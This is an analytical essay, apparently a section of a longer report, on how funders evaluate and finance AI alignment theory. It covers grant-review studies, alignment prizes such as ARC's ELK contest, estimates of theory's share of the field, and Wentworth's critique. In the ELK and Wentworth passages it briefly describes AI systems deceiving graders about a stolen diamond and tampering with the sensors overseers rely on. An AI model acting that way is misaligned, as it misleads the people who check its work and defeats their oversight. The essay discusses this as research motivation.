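Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They found that rank poorly predicted productivity among the 102,740 grants in the top 20%.

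Both results can be right, because a committee can improve the average of thousands of awards and still be almost no help in choosing between two good proposals. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, far less than the standard deviation of 574. Funders of alignment theory make few awards and often have to choose between good proposals. They also lack the NIH's roughly 200 specialist committees.

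### Do funders penalise risk?

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied what happened when scientists applied to renew NIH grants. They measured the riskiness of 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015 in four ways, using the papers each cycle produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth.

| Sign of risk-taking | Gap in renewal rate | Relative decline |
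|---|---|---|
| Results were extreme, either very good or very bad | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Results displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 percentage points | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from their own earlier research | 6.9 percentage points | 15.2% |
| The topic stood out from what others in the field studied | 4.0 percentage points | 9.5% |

Novel research was more likely to be renewed, so novelty alone does not explain the penalty for risky work. Alignment theory is both novel and risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found a larger penalty for new investigators, a group that includes most independent theorists.

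Some penalty for risk may be sensible, because scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH penalizes risk too much, partly because the risky grants it did renew led to more citations in patents. That evidence is suggestive at best. If risky grants are held to a higher standard, the ones that meet it should do better on average, even if funding the best of the rejected ones would have been a waste of money.

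For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 proposals from a pool of 150 and hid the applicants' names. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, although moderate novelty raised scores. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, apparently because they could see more of the faults. But Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average.

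The Long-Term Future Fund relied on references from MIRI researchers who knew whom they were recommending. A blind review by the same researchers would have been much stronger evidence, so the harshness of experts does not necessarily vindicate the fund's reliance on those references.

Much of the caution may arise when reviewers decide as a group. Franzoni and Veugelers describe ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were about 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores, compared with an average success rate of 21.4%. At the European Research Council, which set out to fund risky science, applicants whose earlier work was highly novel were also less likely to win grants. Early-career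 applicants who were rejected then did less novel research, so a funder's caution can also affect what researchers propose.

Averaging reviewers' scores can have a similar effect. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically do this, and that it works against new ideas because they rarely get consistently high ratings. The S-process avoids this kind of averaging. In *Peer review* (2022), Gallo and Schmaling report another obstacle. When they gave scientists mock reviews to evaluate, a proposal's risks affected the scores more than its strengths did.

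Academic journals seem less hostile to novelty. Wadley's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* describes a study of 49 journals whose reviewers favoured novel papers that were well connected to existing research. Journal reviewers can read the finished work, while grant panels have only a proposal. The same difference probably applies to alignment theory, where a reviewer may be able to check a proof but can hardly predict whether someone will find one.

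These studies can also help funders choose between kinds of theory. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the most cited papers tend to be largely conventional, with a touch of something unusual. This favours work that applies an established subject, such as complexity theory, to alignment over attempts to build a new subject from nothing. They also report a "pivot penalty", meaning that research tends to have less impact the further researchers have moved from their earlier work. UK AISI asked economists and physicists to make this kind of move, so it should expect them to succeed less often than their reputations suggest.

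### What each way of funding asks of the funder

A funder can choose a method based on what it can judge. The table compares peer review and funding people with two other methods, prizes and the programme-manager model that DARPA made famous. In that model, an agency hires a technical expert for a few years as a programme manager, who picks a goal, pays several teams to pursue it, and can cancel work that is not succeeding.

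| Method | What the funder needs to know | Where this knowledge is missing in alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Who can judge the proposals | Few people can, and many already have a stake in an approach |
| Long-term funding of people | Who is able, and when to stop paying | Short records, and results that outsiders struggle to read |
| Programme manager with power to cancel | Which goal is worth pursuing, and what failure would look like | A theory can go years without a clear sign of either success or failure |
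| Prize | What counts as a solution, and how to check it | Often nobody has defined the problem precisely enough |

Funding people requires the least knowledge of the research itself, which helps explain why the Long-Term Future Fund's managers so often relied on it. A programme manager needs the most technical knowledge but can also correct mistakes fastest. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning phase shows that programme managers do have this power. However, ARIA was reacting to rapid progress by AI companies, so the case does not show that a manager can tell when a theory itself is failing.

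A funder that offers a prize does not have to guess who will succeed or how. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The best answer came from John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself to make clocks. Parliament could leave the method open because it had stated exactly what it wanted and could test any answer on a sea voyage. The disadvantage is that the entrants carry the risk. They have to support themselves until somebody wins, so prizes suit work that people can do cheaply or already have support to do.

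### Prizes for alignment theory

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 from Paul Christiano for new, publicly posted work on understanding alignment (*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, 2017). Entries could be of any length, and no organisation backed the contest. More than 40 entries arrived in two months. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success, gave six winners $15,000 in total, and opened another round.

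The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a larger contest in early 2022 on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train an AI system to answer a question honestly when it knows the answer and people can't check it. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone. But people who grade its answers from the footage will reward it for saying that the diamond is safe.

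| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |

The figures for the AI Alignment Prize come from LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which gives a total of $50,000, although the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The number of entries fell by three-quarters while the average payment per entry rose fivefold, so low prize money is unlikely to explain the decline. LessWrong names two other obstacles, the prize's lack of prestige and the time the organisers had to spend on it.

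The contest did attract good work. Slepnev's *Announcement* lists two first prizes of $7,500 in the fourth round, one to Alexander Turner for attainable utility preservation and one to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, which describes the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant already worked at MIRI, so their prize rewarded research that another funder was paying for. Turner received his first Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2019, after the round had closed. The prize may have helped him get noticed, but Oliver Habryka's published reasons for the grant were about how Turner studied and who had endorsed him.

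This much money could not have supported anyone new. If an entry took a month of full-time work, a first-round entrant would have earned about $375 for it on average. One reader commented that none of the winners he knew of had a full-time project outside alignment, though an earlier winner replied that he had developed his entry in his spare time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a much more precise question than the AI Alignment Prize, and a quick way to judge answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that ARC was interested in the worst case. For every training strategy it had considered, ARC could describe a situation in which the model would know better and still give a plainly wrong answer. One such situation was therefore enough to defeat a proposal, and the judges did not have to estimate how likely it was. This is a clever way to review speculative theory, but a demanding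 one, since a method that fails only in bizarre situations might still be very useful.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC first assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, and honourable mentions received $1,000 each. Nobody solved the problem, and ARC went on to look for a different approach through heuristic arguments. But the contest got many people to spend a few weeks on a hard theoretical question, and it gave ARC a large sample of how they thought. One entrant wrote in the post's discussion that he had mostly gone down "(what seem to be) blind alleys" but had learned some basics of machine learning.

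Recruitment was an explicit aim of a later contest. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda by October 2023, and said the winner might be offered a research job. Recruitment is probably the best use of prizes in alignment theory, because it lets a funder find able people before committing to a salary. A long grant can then pay for the years of work that a contest cannot fund.

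### Where the comparison breaks down

A funder of basic science can succeed in many ways. If a government backs 300 unrelated lines of research, and each has a 1% chance of transforming some industry, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The government need not care which line succeeds or which industry benefits. Azoulay and Greenblatt use a similar assumption, that the projects in a portfolio have largely independent chances of success, to argue that funders can bear more risk than individual scientists.

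Many branches of alignment theory depend on the same uncertain assumptions about what advanced AI will be like, so funders cannot rely on hundreds of independent chances. The theory also has one intended use, so funders can't count an unrelated benefit as a success. If logical induction turned out to improve weather forecasting, Flexner would have welcomed the result, but donors who wanted to prevent a catastrophe would be no closer to their goal.

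Funders of basic science can also wait for a theory to prove useful. Franzoni and Veugelers note that novel papers take longer than others to become highly cited, even though they are more likely to end up among the most cited. If a correct but unused theory has the same chance each year of being put to practical use, and the average wait is 20 years, the chance that somebody uses it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/20), or about 22%. The other 78% of cases would still count as successes in basic science, but they would come too late for alignment if dangerous AI arrives in five years.

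Defenders of alignment theory can reply that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If a funder thinks five years and 30 years are equally likely, the chance that the same theory is in use in time rises to about 50%, because its chance of being in use within 30 years is 78%. This reply is sound for a funder who gives real weight to long timelines, but it conflicts with Resolution's expectation that superintelligence may be only two or three years away.

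They can also argue that long delays are typical of theory developed without a use in mind, whereas alignment theorists start with one. Turing's work includes an example of each. His 1936 work took more than a decade to lead to general-purpose electronic computers. But when he joined Britain's codebreakers in 1939, he designed a machine for attacking the German Enigma cipher, and the first one was running within a year. If the automation argument holds, the delay for alignment theory could be even shorter.

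The codebreakers knew within hours whether an idea had worked, because a correctly deciphered message was readable German. Most alignment theorists have no such quick check. The wartime precedent therefore fits theory that researchers can test on present systems, such as estimates of rare misbehaviour that they can check by brute force, much better than it fits agent foundations. For theory about systems that do not yet exist, the defenders have to rely on the slower examples of Faraday and Shannon, and hope there is enough time for the theory to become useful.

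## The dispute over whether funders undervalue theory

Some theorists believe funders pass over good theory because it rarely produces quick results. Their critics think funders are right to prefer experiments. Neither side has reliable figures to argue from, because nobody has accurately measured what share of people or money goes to theory.

### Theory's share of people and money

The most detailed count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, which Coefficient Giving paid for. It sorts a year of research, through November 2025, into about 70 agendas and estimates how many people work full-time on many of them. Its *Theory* category contains nine agendas.

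| Agenda | Subject | Papers and posts | Full-time researchers | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Agency, optimisation and decision theory | 10 | No estimate | None |
| Tiling agents | Staying aligned through self-modification | 4 | 1–10 | None |
| High-actuation spaces | Describing an AI's goals whatever it runs on | 7 | 1–10 | None |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety method works given enough resources | 4 | 5–10 | UK AISI |
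| Heuristic explanations | Predicting rare behaviour from a network's internals | 5 | 1–10 | None |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Predicting traits such as power-seeking | 10 | 1–10 | None |
| Other corrigibility | Systems that accept correction | 9 | 1–10 | None |
| Natural abstractions | Concepts that different minds share | 10 | 1–10 | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents | 6 | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |

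The nine agendas account for 65 papers and posts, about 8% of the roughly 800 links in the review. Excluding agent foundations, the estimates add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total for technical AI safety at about 600, twice as many as in 2022, so theorists would make up 2% to 12% of the field.

The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 1 to 10 people worked in Alex Altair's agent-foundations group, Altair replied that the group had averaged two that year. If the six agendas marked "1–10" in 2025 also had two people each, the total would be 20 to 25, or 3% to 4% of the field.

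These shares also depend heavily on what counts as theory. Arb Research puts "Guaranteed-Safe AI", with 10 to 100 people, in a different category, although much of ARIA's mathematics belongs there. Including it would change the range to between 4% and 29%. Arb Research's theory category also excludes debate but includes "other corrigibility", which covers a post proposing that AI assistants have a direct line to their developers. The size of the field is just as uncertain. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means improving a model by adjusting it in response to its output. That is nearly as many as the other analysis's total for all of technical AI safety.

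According to the review's *Methodology*, the same paper can appear under several agendas, and the reviewers redraw the categories each year, so comparing editions would not show whether theory is growing. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. They therefore probably undercount the early, hard-to-explain theory that advocates say funders overlook. One reader also found that three titles listed for their group's work did not exist, although the links led to real research.

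The funding figures are worse. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant to show funders how much each area had received, but its compilers found this hard, and the 2025 edition does not collate funding. That edition names no funder for natural abstractions, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $488,000 for John Wentworth and David Lorell that year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares funders' sizes, but its figures are often best guesses, and it may count the same money twice when one funder gives to another.

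The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail for a rough estimate of theory's share of its AI funding. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers the 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025. AI work received about $29.5 million, and the theory grants described earlier make up about 7.5% of that. This is close to theory's share of the work in the review, so the fund does not seem to underfund theorists relative to their number. But the number of theorists depends on past funding, so a field can receive a fair amount per researcher and still be much too small.

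One large safety group can receive more than all these theorists together. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, almost 14 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's theory total. Resolution's $160 million then put theory ahead in 2026, although some of that money will pay for experiments.

### Wentworth's charge

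In December 2024, Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

His main explanation is a selection effect. Alice and Bob, two imaginary new researchers, get short grants. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same time on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and "funders keep funding him". Bob's output is easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

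Differences in renewal rates can shift a field toward easier problems. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and funders renew 20% of the first group and 80% of the second each year. After three renewals, about one person is left on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones. This can happen even if funders don't dislike hard problems. The same shift would occur if the hard problems were hopeless, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could, in principle, be the right ones to work on.

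Wentworth also thinks researchers avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier problem. She may then tell herself that it is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the harder one. If many researchers behave like Carol, a funder who wants to support work on the hardest problems will receive few applications.

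He blames recruitment most of all. The field has drawn many of its newcomers from university clubs associated with effective altruism, and he thinks most of them lack the technical skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He wants people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field. More money for theory would not by itself fix the problem he describes.

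Wentworth's complaint therefore differs from the claim that funders undervalue theory. Bob works on debate, which has a large theoretical side, and Wentworth says that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard problems. He also assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His own career is a partial counterexample, since the Long-Term Future Fund has given him $445,000 for highly speculative theory. But he already had a strong reputation when he received the larger grants, and his success is weak evidence about theorists who gave up early.

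### How selection could work without hostility

A reviewer who cannot judge theory may reject all of it even if she is right about its average quality. Suppose a fund supports any proposal that scores at least 80 out of 100. Among both theory and experimental proposals, 10% deserve such a score and the average proposal deserves 50. The reviewer scores experimental proposals accurately but cannot tell good theory from bad, so she gives every theory proposal 50. The fund then supports the best 10% of experimental proposals and no theory.

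Open Philanthropy admitted to this kind of ignorance about agent foundations in its 2025 call. It set a high bar, which was a reasonable precaution against wasting money but does not help a reviewer recognise good work. The fund in the example would do better to find one reviewer who could tell the proposals apart.

Theorists also compete for funding with researchers who can promise results sooner. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who study a model's internals to solve specific safety problems and test their methods on "proxy tasks", simpler stand-ins for the real problem. They hope to quickly develop tools with measurable effects, such as a probe that detects hidden goals. A funder can see within months whether such a probe works on its test, but may find it much harder to judge what a theorist has achieved in that time.

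Lesser-known theorists may not reach the review stage. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder in the field, with 184 grants listed for 2025 in its AI fund, and says it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. If its staff follow experimental work more closely, they will hear of more experimenters. The 2025 open call partly remedied this, since anyone could apply.

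MIRI's reputation may have hurt other theorists too. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, and thinks many people concluded that all similar research was doomed when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". That would be a mistake, because MIRI tried only some of the possible approaches. But a funder may learn something from the failure of the group that knew the subject best, particularly if a new applicant relies on the same assumptions.

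Richard Ngo, who works on a theory of intelligent agency, thinks the alignment community's mistake was partly intellectual. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a summary of his retrospective, he believes science advances when people develop new concepts that together form a new way of seeing a subject. He thinks the community failed to recognise this and lost recruits to machine learning's way of seeing AI. If he is right, a funder that asks each project for a separate result could miss work whose value appears only when several ideas are combined. However, a confused theory can also look like a set of ideas that have not yet been combined.

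### The case for relying on experiments

Critics of theory point to how deep learning developed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude tricks and intuition. It predicts that researchers will align deep-learning systems in much the same way. The essay credits Paul Christiano with useful conceptual contributions, including eliciting latent knowledge, but dismisses his later work on heuristic arguments as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". A funder could therefore share the essay's objection to formal theory and still pay for careful conceptual writing.

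This history is good evidence about making models more capable but weaker evidence about alignment, where, as Irving argues, developers might not get a second attempt. It still makes it doubtful that a theory of neural networks will arrive in time, since machine-learning researchers have also wanted one for many years.

Experiments can also show researchers that an approach isn't working. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's work in 2025 includes a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's internal activity into meaningful pieces. The method had done badly on practical tasks, and the team gave it lower priority. Mathematicians working on idealised agents have no practical tasks on which to test their ideas, and could spend years on a definition that describes no real system.

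Theorists have other ways to find mistakes, including criticism. The same Arb Research review includes David Matolcsi's list of obstacles in the Alignment Research Center's agenda and a post by Max Harms about serious flaws in a proposal for AI systems that accept correction. Such criticism can expose a bad argument, but it is less likely to reveal a false assumption that everyone shares. The reviewers also found that detailed technical criticism is fairly rare.

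Agreement among theorists is another possible sign of progress. In a passage that Arb Research quotes, Abram Demski recalls that his research partnerships tended to drift apart over a decade, until conversations with his usual colleagues suddenly became more concrete and they seemed to arrive at "a shared space". This is some evidence of progress, because people following their own tastes might not have converged. But Demski and his colleagues had been talking to each other throughout, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a successful test would be.

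Defenders of current methods can also point to improvements in the models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reports that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written specifications. But the essay concludes that this improvement was too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. This evidence supports funding experiments but doesn't show that experiments alone will be enough.

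The critics' most direct evidence is that AI developers use little alignment theory, a point Resolution's founders made themselves when they launched. By contrast, Arb Research finds that most of the industry funds iterative alignment and inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave more generally. Companies pay for methods that improve their current products, so their spending is a poor guide to what a future system will need. It does show that developers use some experimental safety work.

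How strongly theory's lack of practical uses counts against it depends on how many uses should have been expected. Suppose about 20 theorists have worked full time for ten years since 2016, for a total of 200 years of work. If every 20 years of safety research normally produces one method that developers adopt, theorists should have produced about ten, and the chance of their producing none would be e^(−10), or less than one in 20,000. If the normal rate is one method per 500 years of work, the expected number is 0.4 and the chance of none is about 67%. Nobody has measured this rate for experimental research, so the critics' evidence is suggestive but hard to weigh.

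Counting uses may also miss some of theory's influence. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, finds that they rarely disappear entirely and more often become less prominent or part of something else. If a developer adopts an idea after others have absorbed it, the original theorist may get no credit. But advocates who claim this kind of influence should be able to trace it, since otherwise anyone could make the same claim for a failed theory.

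Critics also argue that time is short. According to Arb Research, the leaders of AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research. If the earlier dates are right, a theory that needs 20 years of human work is useless unless the automation argument succeeds. But an experiment that finishes next spring is also useless if its result does not apply to much more capable systems, which is Wentworth's complaint about Bob.

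### Easy problems or tractable ones?

Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay on LessWrong disagreed about his main claim. One thought much of what he condemned was "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he had mostly described a difference in taste between researchers who like physics and those who like machine learning. This reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees, and that the field was still growing, including many approaches within agent foundations. But the reviewer agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

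This disagreement depends on how likely a researcher is to solve a hard problem. Suppose solving it is worth 100 and a year's work has a 1% chance of success, while an easier problem is worth 5 and has a 50% chance. The expected value is 1 for the hard problem and 2.5 for the easier one, so Bob is right to choose the easier one. If the right person would have a 5% chance at the hard problem, its expected value rises to 5, and a funder should prefer it. Wentworth believes such people exist because he has met physicists who saw ways to start on problems that defeated most newcomers. This is why he cares so much about recruitment, but a few promising first reactions are not enough to establish a 5% chance of success.

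Wentworth praised the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, for working on the hard problems, but not all the theorists he admires share his view of the field. According to the same reviewer, Kosoy liked the essay, while Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complained that Wentworth did not try to understand the work he was criticising.

Another reviewer found the essay insightful but disagreed with its picture of good research. The reviewer thought that people with well-developed taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Abraham Flexner would have agreed. This makes it hard for funders to use a simple rule, because a researcher who chooses a tractable problem out of curiosity looks much like one who is avoiding a harder problem.

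### Telling bias from good judgement

Funders' recent choices suggest that they object mainly to theory they cannot check. In 2025, Open Philanthropy welcomed mathematics that it could test early, but was wary of agent foundations. This fits both the selection effect that Wentworth describes and a sound judgement that untested theory usually fails. Even the 2016 review of MIRI cannot settle which explanation is right, since its reviewers were judging theory whose usefulness nobody could yet observe.

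Even if funders published their rejections, comparing how often theory and experimental proposals get funded would not show whether funders undervalue theory. Studies of medical grants find a penalty for risky research, but a lower funding rate for theory could simply mean that theory proposals are worse on average. Similar rates could still mask a bias if theorists apply only when they have something unusually good.

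A better test would compare the results of grants that barely passed. If funders demand more of theorists, the weakest theory projects they support should succeed more often than the weakest experiments they support. Comparing averages can suggest that theorists face a higher bar even when they don't. Suppose a funder supports every project with at least a 10% chance of success. It funds two theory projects, with chances of 50% and 10%, and ten experiments with a 15% chance each. The theory projects succeed 30% of the time on average, twice as often as the experiments, although the weaker theory project had a lower chance than any of the experiments. Comparing the grants that barely passed would require many more theory grants than any funder has made, and an agreed measure of success.

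A funder could test its reviewers by giving them old proposals, half of them theoretical, with the names removed, and asking which ones led to work that other researchers later built on. If the reviewers did well on experiments but no better than chance on theory, their low scores for new theory would be very weak evidence about its quality, and the funder would have good reason to find other reviewers or to judge applicants by their past work. If they did well on both, theorists would have to take the low scores more seriously. The field is small enough that reviewers would recognise some of the proposals, so the funder would have to leave out the famous ones.
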